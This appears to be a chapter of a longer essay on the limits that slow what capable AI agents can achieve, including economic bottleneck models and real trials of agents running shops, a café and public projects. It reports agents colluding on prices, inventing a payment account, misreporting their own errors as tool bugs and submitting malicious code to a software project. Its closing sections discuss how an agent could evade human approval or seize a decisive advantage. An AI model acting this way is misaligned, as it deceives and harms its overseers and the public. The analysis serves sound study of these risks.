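The bus agent has time for only six rounds of changes in its two years, and faster thinking might not add a seventh. Suppose each round takes 17 weeks. The agent spends two weeks studying the figures and choosing the next change, then waits 15 weeks for the council to meet, the new service to start and passengers to respond. Even if the agent could think instantly, each round would take 15 weeks, and it would still complete only six.

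Some people expect AI to transform society within a few years, while others expect it to take decades. Both groups accept that delays like these exist, but they disagree about how many of them a very capable AI could shorten.

### What intelligence has to wait for

An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, suggests thinking about the returns to intelligence in the same way. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and he wrote the essay to describe how well things could go. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five factors that would still hold it back:

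- The speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow and people take time to reply, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and being cleverer would not supply the measurements.
- Intrinsic complexity. Chaos limits how far ahead even a very powerful AI can predict.
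- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments can greatly reduce the effect of a technology that works, such as supersonic flight.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and there is a limit to how many transistors fit on a chip.

Most of these factors also slow an agent's human opponents. The constraints from humans are a partial exception. Amodei assumes an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm anyone, but an agent without such scruples could skip a safety trial or forge a permit when law-abiding rivals would not, though it would still need other people's cooperation.

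Amodei expects AI to get around most of these obstacles eventually, and treats only the physical laws as absolute. An AI could help physicists build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what biologists now learn from live animals. He therefore thinks that other factors will limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, and that the main uncertainty is how fast this will happen.

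For biology, he guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in the field, and that these discoveries depend mostly on ingenuity. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

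The CRISPR story suggests that insight was scarce, but CRISPR's importance is easier to see in hindsight. A biologist in 1990 would have had to pick it out from all the other poorly understood features of bacteria, which would have taken some experiments. Amodei partly allows for this. He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them, each time learning something they couldn't have deduced.

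Amodei also argues that better ideas can shorten steps that look purely bureaucratic. Drug trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

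The same is true of the bus agent's experiments. Suppose daily ridership typically varies by 5,000 trips from day to day by chance. The agent would need about 100 days of figures to be reasonably sure that a change had added 1,000 trips a day. If the change added 10,000, a single day might be enough. An agent with better ideas would therefore also learn faster, although passengers would still need time to hear about the new service and change their habits.

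### The most that perfect machines could add

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a way to calculate how much faster research would go if machines did most of it extremely well. He treats research as a large set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. A number called θ (theta) describes how far success at some tasks can make up for weakness at others. When θ is below 0, the weakest tasks, which economists call bottlenecks, hold back the whole project.

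At θ = −1, the project's output is the harmonic mean of its tasks' outputs. If half the tasks improve a millionfold and the rest stay the same, the project's output only doubles. As θ goes to minus infinity, the project's output approaches that of its weakest task.

When researchers divide a fixed budget between people and machines as well as possible, the rate of progress in Jones's model is:

progress = K × D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b)

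- D is the budget, and K stands for everything else that stays fixed.
- γ is the share of tasks that machines do.
- μ/M is what a machine costs per unit of work, and w/H is what a person costs.
- b is θ/(θ − 1), which is positive whenever θ is below 0.

The largest possible speed-up follows in three steps:

1. Suppose machines start at cost parity, meaning that a machine and a person both cost c per unit of work. The bracket is then c^b, and progress is K × D / c.
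2. Now make the machines infinitely productive, so that their work costs nothing. The machine term vanishes and leaves (1 − γ)c^b in the bracket.
3. Divide the new rate of progress by the old one. K, D and c cancel, and since 1/b equals 1 + 1/|θ|, the result is:

maximum speed-up = (1/(1 − share))^(1 + 1/|θ|)

If machines do 90% of the tasks, 1/(1 − share) is 10, and the speed-up is 10 raised to an exponent that depends on θ. At θ = −1, the exponent is 2, so research goes 100 times as fast. As θ goes to minus infinity, the exponent falls toward 1 and the speed-up falls toward 10-fold.

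Jones states the maximum speed-up in terms of the machines' share of spending. At cost parity this equals their share of tasks, so his formula agrees with the one above. His examples start from other assumptions. In the most dramatic one, machines already do half of the tasks, four times as cheaply as people would. They then become infinitely productive and take over 90% of the remaining human tasks, which leaves people with 5% of all tasks. The formula above gives a 400-fold speed-up when machines do 95% of tasks. But research with the existing cheap machines is already 1.78 times as fast as it would be at cost parity, so the further speed-up is 400/1.78, which gives Jones's figure of 225.

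These large numbers depend on being able to spend the money saved on machine tasks on human tasks. When machines do 90% of the tasks at cost parity, the human tasks take 10% of the budget. Once the machines cost nothing, the whole budget can go to the human tasks, which pays for ten times as much human work at the same wages. Sometimes money can't buy more of the scarce input, because only a few people have the necessary skill or because the input is time. If the human work can't expand at all, Jones's model gives a smaller maximum, (1/(1 − share))^(1/|θ|).

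| Share of tasks done by machines | Human work can expand, θ = −1 | Human work can expand, θ → −∞ | Human work fixed, θ = −1 | Human work fixed, θ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 (no gain) |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 (no gain) |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 (no gain) |

With the human work fixed and θ at −1, the model matches Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If 90% of a ten-hour job becomes instant, the other hour remains, so the job finishes ten times as fast. Amdahl's law is probably the better guide to delays, because a bigger budget won't produce the results of a ten-year health study in one year.

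The strength of bottlenecks, measured by θ, therefore matters a great deal. Jones cites estimates he made with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was below 0 in every field and about −1 in the median field. They estimated θ by comparing teams of different people, so the figure may not hold for differences between people and machines. Jones also gives the example of economics, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation with a large dataset that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much.

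In Jones's model, the share of tasks that AI can do usually matters more than how well it does them. With θ at −1 and today's mix of people and machines as the starting point, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until machines take over about half of what human researchers now do. If machines take over 60%, they must become about 100 times as productive to reach that speed-up, and if they take over 80%, about ten times as productive. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiments.

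The calculation assumes that the share of tasks AI can do stays fixed as its skill rises, but a more intelligent AI could presumably do more of them. If it learned to design experiments, supervise a laboratory and negotiate with suppliers, its share would rise, and the returns to intelligence would be larger than the calculation suggests. Jones also points to an opposite effect, which is that the economy depends on many fields at once, so slow progress in some of them can hold back overall progress even if AI transforms the rest.

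A speed-up far short of tenfold would still matter. Jones observes that if AI raised growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years, compared with about 15 times without AI.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part. The intelligence part is everything that someone could do remotely, which may be a large share of work, since about 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the pandemic. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought.

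Kording and Marinescu argue that people make things by physical means, and that intelligence can at best make those means as efficient as possible. Suppose a city has 100 buses and each makes eight trips a day. A better timetable might raise this to ten by cutting the time that buses spend empty or parked. After that, the city can only run more trips if it buys more buses. They use the term "intelligence saturation" for cases where further intelligence adds less and less.

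Whether it happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the two inputs are complements, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful, and if it is above 1, they are substitutes. Suppose intelligence and physical inputs count equally, and that each input and total output start at 1. Intelligence then grows 100-fold while the physical inputs stay the same.

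- If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises to 1.98, and no amount of intelligence can take it past 2.
- If the elasticity is 2, output rises to about 30 and has no upper limit.

Much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts is therefore about the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, which researchers could in principle measure. Economists who expect mild effects implicitly assume that the inputs are complements, while AI experts who expect explosive growth assume that they are substitutes. Kording and Marinescu side with the economists in their main simulation, but they take their elasticity from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing. Nobody has measured the elasticity directly for advanced AI, so the saturation in their simulation follows from an assumption.

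They offer some evidence for that assumption. School districts that taught remotely during the pandemic did significantly worse than others, which suggests that good materials can't replace a teacher in the room. Computing became dramatically cheaper over several decades but added only moderately to economic growth. The evidence from computing is harder to interpret, because older computers could do only a small share of the tasks that involve thinking. An AI that could do nearly all of them might have a much larger effect even if the elasticity stayed the same.

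How easily intelligence substitutes for other inputs can also change as people find new ways to do things. A video call can now replace many journeys, so intelligence and software have become better substitutes for transport. This would help an agent trying to reduce traffic, but not one trying to get more people to ride buses.

### From a new method to everyday use

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to organisations, social norms and laws. They expect the whole process to take decades because each stage has its own speed limit.

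Developers often learn what is wrong with a product only when people use it, which limits how fast they can improve it. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades. A mistake in traffic can kill someone, so developers could expand their trials only gradually.

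Testing in advance can miss serious faults. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the doctor's diagnosis.

Organisations also have to change before they benefit much from a new technology. Electric generators were already widespread when they began to make a visible difference to productivity, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who only replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Many firms had to experiment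 to work out how to do this.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI tends to speed up steps that were not bottlenecks. Earlier software has already made many of these steps efficient, and the obstacles that remain are often regulations or institutions that are hard to reform. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though everyone involved can see the drawbacks. In fields such as law, the gains can also cancel out, as when both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents and neither gets closer to winning.

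A product's availability is a poor guide to how much people use it. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

An AI might be able to redesign the businesses that adopt it, which electric motors could not do for factories. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a largely sympathetic review of the argument, suggests several replies open to people who expect rapid change. An AI might learn a company's existing way of working, so the company would not have to reorganise. It might be so useful that people adopted it quickly despite the obstacles. Or a few early users, such as start-ups or countries with little regulation, might do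 so well that more cautious competitors had to follow or go out of business, much as Uber grew by disregarding taxi laws.

These replies are stronger for some obstacles than for others. An AI that can read a firm's messages and watch its staff at work could learn much of what a new employee learns, so the firm would have less to explain and reorganise. This would do little to speed up a regulator, or a hospital that wanted a year of evidence before trusting the system with patients. Competition can push firms to move quickly, but they have less reason to rush when mistakes are expensive. Uber could ignore taxi laws only because customers wanted its service and many cities were slow to enforce them.

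*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects to the evidence on adoption. It argues that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons than the personal computer, and that they spread in years rather than decades. Surveys of adults also miss the AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably some of the heaviest users. But the essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow diffusion. Its main objection is that a slow change can still be unprecedented.

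AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a broader objection, predicting that AI systems will begin to improve themselves in a loop within 2 to 10 years and that the resulting systems will be so capable that present judgements about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design, but they concede in their later guide that they are more likely to be wrong if such a loop begins.

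AI self-improvement would probably avoid many of these speed limits for a while, since much of the work is programming and running experiments on computers. But self-improvement would not by itself shorten a council's procedures or a drug trial. The AI Futures argument therefore also assumes that a sufficiently capable system would find new ways around such delays. That is possible, but a forecast of rapid self-improvement isn't evidence for it.

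The slow spread of new technology also limits a single agent less than it limits the whole economy. Electricity had to reach thousands of factories before it changed national productivity, but one well-run electric factory could take customers from its competitors long before that. An agent that controlled one company would need only that company to reorganise, and it would have an advantage if rivals were slow to adopt AI.

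### Measurements from 2026

Bottlenecks should be easy to see in software, because AI has become very good at writing code, but other people still have to handle a program before anyone uses it. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

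Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how such a gap could arise. If coding originally made up about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would raise releases by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%. This calculation is simplified, because more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean that programmers finish the same work sooner. They may be trying out more ideas or writing code that they later throw away. AI could also take over testing and review, which would remove part of the bottleneck.

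The downloads depend on people's limited time to find, try and use new software, which programmers don't control. That time doesn't grow by 30% when developers release 30% more programs.

Firms are adopting AI steadily but not explosively. The US Census Bureau has repeatedly asked American firms the same question about AI use, and the share using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace of half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50%.

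A straight-line projection is probably too pessimistic, since new technologies often spread faster once they are common. The share also counts firms, so a company that has handed most of its work to AI counts the same as one that occasionally uses a chatbot to draft a letter. The figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most organisations change slowly, but they are much weaker evidence of how far the fastest ones have gone.

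### Robots, simulations and parallel experiments

Optimists can accept Jones's model and still expect very rapid change, if AI can take over nearly all the tasks that now limit progress. Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that does the whole job, including inventing new methods and running experiments through laboratory robots or by directing people. He thinks sceptics go wrong by imagining it as a tool for analysing data. Robots could replace slow manual work, accurate simulations could replace many physical tests, and AI could run thousands of the remaining experiments at once. Millions of copies of the AI could also look for ways round each obstacle, giving most obstacles far more thought than people ever have.

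Running experiments in parallel can save a lot of time, but it takes more equipment and material. Suppose a chemist knows that the best temperature for a reaction lies in one of 1,000 narrow bands, and each week-long test shows whether the best temperature is above or below the one tested. If she tests one temperature a week and halves the range each time, she finds the right band in ten weeks with ten tests. If she runs nine tests at once, each round divides the remaining range into ten parts, and she needs three weeks and 27 tests. If she runs 999 tests at once, she finishes in one week, but uses about 100 times as much material as she would testing one temperature at a time.

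Extra laboratories help when a chemist can list all the useful tests in advance, but not when nobody can design the second experiment without the result of the first. Amodei thinks that many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

Agents also can't always save time by running trials in parallel, because some things exist only once. The bus agent could try eight fares in eight districts at once and learn in one round what would otherwise take eight, but passengers travel between districts and compare prices, so the trials could affect one another. The agent can't test eight versions of a council election at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that experiments on people and organisations have social costs, and they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't,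 let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly.

Accurate simulations avoid these limits. AlphaZero could practise very quickly because the rules of chess are a perfect simulation of chess. To simulate a human body or a city well, an AI would need data that may come only from slow experiments. Early simulations could still help researchers choose which experiments to run, and the results would improve later simulations. For processes that take decades, such as ageing, Amodei thinks researchers most need reliable early signs of the final outcome. Under Goodhart's law, a treatment chosen to improve those signs might not extend life, so someone would still have to check that treated people lived longer.

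Robots would relax the physical limit in Kording and Marinescu's model, which assumes that physical work is much harder to automate than thinking. If 1,000 robots could build another 1,000 in six months, and the population kept doubling at that rate, there would be about a million after five years. With a doubling time of two months, it would take 20 months. A very capable AI might shorten the doubling time with better designs, but the mines, power stations and factories that supply the robots would have to grow as fast as the number of robots. The early doublings would also depend on factories that people own and run.

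All three methods need someone's permission, whether for a building site, a trial or access to data. The COVID vaccines show that people can grant permission very quickly when they want the result. An agent whose aims most people shared might get permission as quickly, particularly in an emergency. An agent whose aims they opposed would have to hide those aims or manage without permission, and a project involving a million robots would be hard to hide.

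## How AI agents have performed in open-ended real-world work

Since 2025, a few organisations have put AI agents in charge of small businesses and public projects. Like the bus agent, these agents had to decide what to do, get people to help and deal with the results. An agent may fail because it lacks skill, because it lacks information or access, or because people respond in ways that defeat it. These causes often overlap, but greater intelligence directly helps only with a lack of skill.

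### A shop in an office fridge

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the workplace messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

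The shop lost money, and Anthropic published a list of the reasons. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It charged $3 for Coke Zero, which staff could get free from a fridge next to the shop, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Claudius had the information it needed in each case, so these look like failures of skill.

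Other losses came from customer pressure that a firmer shopkeeper would have resisted. Anthropic's employees asked for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Employees also talked it into discounts. After one of them questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

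On 1 April, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Claudius became much better at finding products, pricing them above cost and completing sales with honest customers.

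Claudius remained easy to trick. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, staff persuaded Claudius that a colleague called Mihir had been elected to the job, and the project's human overseers had to retake control. Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal journalists try the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated it into giving away its whole stock.

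Anthropic tried to stop the giveaways with an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. The two agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. This supports the earlier point that copies of one model make poor backups for each other.

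Much of the improvement may have come from changes other than the better models, because Anthropic changed nearly everything else too. It gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Customers had also begun to tire of demanding discounts. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was simply making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Some tungsten cubes also became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them in-house.

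### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs next tried businesses open to the public. Luna, the agent that took months to act on an employee's lateness, ran a boutique called Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and premises with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month.

Luna, an AI agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, made nearly all the decisions about planning and stocking a San Francisco boutique, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Humans signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening weekend in April 2026, then got one of its two employees to come in at the last minute. The scheduling failure was a mistake, but the lease was a problem of access, and even a more capable agent would have needed a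 human to sign it.

Thirteen days after the opening, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, described growing revenue, agreements with local artists and a new book club. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, put the shop's losses at about $13,000. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone is about $250 a day. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGATE found no customers there.

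Luna may have chosen the wrong goods, or it may be that nobody could make a profit selling candles and board games at that rent. Andon Labs' founders said from the start that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. No human manager ran a similar shop on the same budget, so the losses don't show whether Luna did worse than a person would have.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. An agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, hired the staff and ordered supplies, and human baristas made the coffee. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money went to one-off setup costs.

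The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona's first orders, which included 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona had never seen the kitchen, but a competent manager in that position would have asked whether there was a stove before buying eggs. Willison objects to experiments like this because they burden people who never agreed to take part, such as the police who had to send back one of Mona's applications.

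By November, Andon Labs had switched Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the café was struggling. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report, explains that Mona had found over the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and responded by ordering no fresh food. The only food left was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping. One barista described groups of office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, asking for food and leaving. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

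Mona did reduce waste, which illustrates Goodhart's law. Its records may also have misled it, because they included discarded pastries but not families who walked out. The bus agent's records similarly omit passengers who give up waiting. But Mona could have asked its baristas, who knew what was happening, or ordered ten cinnamon buns one morning to see whether anyone bought them. The newer model had the same options, and the display case was still empty in November.

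### A simulated year of selling

A simulated business can repeat the same year with a different manager, which a real café can't do. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests whether an AI model can run a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which each model manages stock, prices and supplier negotiations for a full simulated year. Each model's score is its average over five attempts. Andon Labs made some of the suppliers adversarial after its experience with real machines.

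In a competitive version of the test, three models each ran a vending machine on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That figure depends on its rivals, so it can't be compared with the score of a model that ran the only machine.

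Newer models have not always done better. Distill Intelligence, a website that tracks news about AI companies, reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs. Forming a cartel takes some skill at cooperation, and in a real city the cartel might have raised profits until a regulator detected it.

Running the simulation five times instead of once removes some of the luck from the comparison. But the simulation also leaves out the unpredictable behavior of real customers, which gave Claudius the most trouble. Simulated customers respond only in ways the designers have allowed for, and few designers would have anticipated that staff would convince Claudius a colleague had been elected chief executive.

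### Public projects in the AI Village

AI Digest runs the AI Village, in which agents from several companies share a group chat and each have a computer with internet access. The agents could send emails, publish websites and post on social media. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Digest reviews 16 goals that it gave the agents between April and December 2025.

AI agents often produced a lot of work that few people saw. For AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*, the agents made more than 50 exhibits, but only six were visible on the museum's public site. They spent most of their time struggling with the website service's permission settings. When their goal was a popular daily puzzle game, AI Digest recorded that they spent 11 days mostly on technical faults and login problems, though they also sent over 120 marketing emails.

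These look like access problems, and the agents blamed the software. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) recounts that in December 2025 they had filled pages with descriptions of supposed computer bugs when an organiser told them that most were user error. In the same week, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive one file. An agent that can't tell its own mistakes from faults in its tools will fix the wrong thing, and its account of why it failed is not good evidence. The summaries of these projects have a similar weakness, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them and AI Digest warns that they may contain inaccuracies.

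The organisers also encouraged the agents in ways a real employer might not. In one message, they urged the agents to keep working on whatever they liked and "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" (AI Digest, 2026).

Fundraising allows a direct comparison over time. AI Village titled its May 2026 article on the subject "More capable AI, less money raised", with the subtitle "It helps if your donors are human". Even a good appeal from an agent raises money only if someone with money reads it and decides to give, and this seems to have mattered more than any improvement in the models.

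### Half a million lines of code

Agents have done far better on large jobs that stay inside a computer. Jarred Sumner ported Bun, his popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He did much of the work with an early version of Claude Fable 5, according to his article *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days.

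Sumner had estimated that the port would take a small team a full year, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. If he was right, the port went about 33 times as fast. He was closely involved, beginning with about three hours of discussion with Claude before it wrote any code. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge. But Willison was able to check part of his account. Sumner wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been using the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed", and Willison found convincing evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code.

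Porting a program suits an AI agent unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and a computer can run both and compare the results. The new version also doesn't have to attract customers, as a café does, because it succeeds if users notice no difference. The same model, Fable 5, reportedly did badly on Vending-Bench, so great skill at programming evidently doesn't guarantee skill at running even a simulated business.

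Research is harder than porting software because there is no known answer to check the work against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

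The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

No customer tricked these agents and no official had to approve their work, so the most likely cause is a lack of skill in deciding what to investigate and what the results meant. This limit of present systems could shrink quickly. The evidence is thin because it covers only two papers. The original authors, who judged the agents' work, may have preferred their own approach, and they presumably had more than six days to develop it. Still, Kirgis and colleagues chose better judges than most such tests have, because few people know a research question as well as someone who has just spent months on it.

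### Who helped and who kept score

People stepped in at many of the points where Andon Labs' agents might have failed completely. They signed Luna's lease, reviewed the dismissal it recommended and stopped the onion contract. Claudius could not buy anything without first checking with a human. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, told Fortune that its businesses have no human "decision-makers", which is true of most daily decisions but not of these. A trial with this much help probably overstates what an agent could do alone.

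The agents also relied on people for physical work. Robots may eventually do this work instead, and in November 2026 the Chinese company AGIBOT had six humanoid robots work in a Shanghai shop for 24 hours. Antena 3's *6 roboți au fost puși să lucreze non-stop, 24 de ore* (2026), a Romanian report, gives the company's own count of 1,730 completed tasks, including 147 coffee orders. Two of the six robots failed the company's performance test. One of them, the cleaner, left the shop after a full rubbish bin blocked its route, and didn't return to its post.

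Most of the business trials come from one company, Andon Labs. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry, where customers know how language models work and enjoy misleading them. Anthropic reports on its own models, and both companies gain attention from a good story. This doesn't obviously make the agents look better than they are, since strange failures make better stories than routine competence.

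These jobs were also small, so neither success nor failure in them is strong evidence of how an agent would do in a larger one. One of Claudius's targets was $15,000 of revenue in a quarter. A city's bus service has thousands of times as much money and many more people who could object, so an agent that ran a fridge well might still fail at running the buses. But an agent with good ideas and poor attention to detail might do better in a large organisation than alone in a small café, because a large organisation has accountants, lawyers and managers who catch mistakes, as the baristas did with the eggs.

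### One maintainer's refusal

Some people who deal with AI agents have to decide whether to accept their work. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, described a case in which an agent submitted a malicious contribution to a software project. The human maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, rejected it despite pressure to approve it.

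The agent was able to write the contribution but needed a maintainer's approval to add it, and the maintainer refused. This shows that human approval can stop an agent in practice, but not how often it does. A maintainer who is tired or faces better-disguised code might approve a malicious contribution, and if nobody recognises it as malicious, it may never be reported.

An agent can also ask more than one person. If each maintainer independently has a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that approaches 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one who accepts. Real maintainers' decisions are not independent, because the first to spot the attack can warn the rest and have the agent's account closed. Persistence helps most when the agent's attempts go unnoticed and it can use any project. If the agent needs one particular project, it has to return to the same maintainer, who now knows what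 to look for.

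## When better decisions turn into dominance

The maintainer who rejected the malicious code worked under limits too. Maintainers get tired, read slowly and often can't tell who is behind an account. To get past one, an agent only needs to do better than the maintainer, even if its forecasts are imperfect and its information is incomplete. Similarly, an agent that wants to run a city or a country only needs to do better than its opponents. The dispute about catastrophic risk depends largely on this point, because many of the limits on an agent also apply to anyone who opposes it.

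Some limits, such as the difficulty of forecasting a close election, hold back an AI agent and its human opponents about equally. Others mostly hold back the agent, which has no vote and usually runs on computers that someone else can switch off. The humans have limits of their own, since they take years to train and can't copy themselves.

A limit that applies to everyone can still favour one side. If a council takes a year to approve anything, shopkeepers who want to keep their parking can wait, while an agent with two years to get a bus lane loses half its time. Slow institutions tend to protect whoever wants things to stay as they are, so the delay would hinder an agent trying to take power from people.

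### How an agent might gain a decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers", which include designing better AI, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, and inventing weapons. Each could help with the others. For example, an agent that made money could buy more computers and use them to design a better version of itself.

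Greater intelligence alone would probably help an AI agent more with AI research and hacking than with manipulating people or building weapons. Research and hacking take place mostly on computers, where an agent can act quickly and see the results, while manipulation and weapons building depend on other people's attention, materials and cooperation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would win even if nobody could say how. They compare it to the chess program Stockfish in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A weaker player can't predict Stockfish's moves, because that would require playing as well as Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will win.

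Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine what follows from every move, but no player can work out all the consequences. When Stockfish plays a move that looks like a blunder, a sensible opponent concludes that the move is probably good and that they have missed something about the position.

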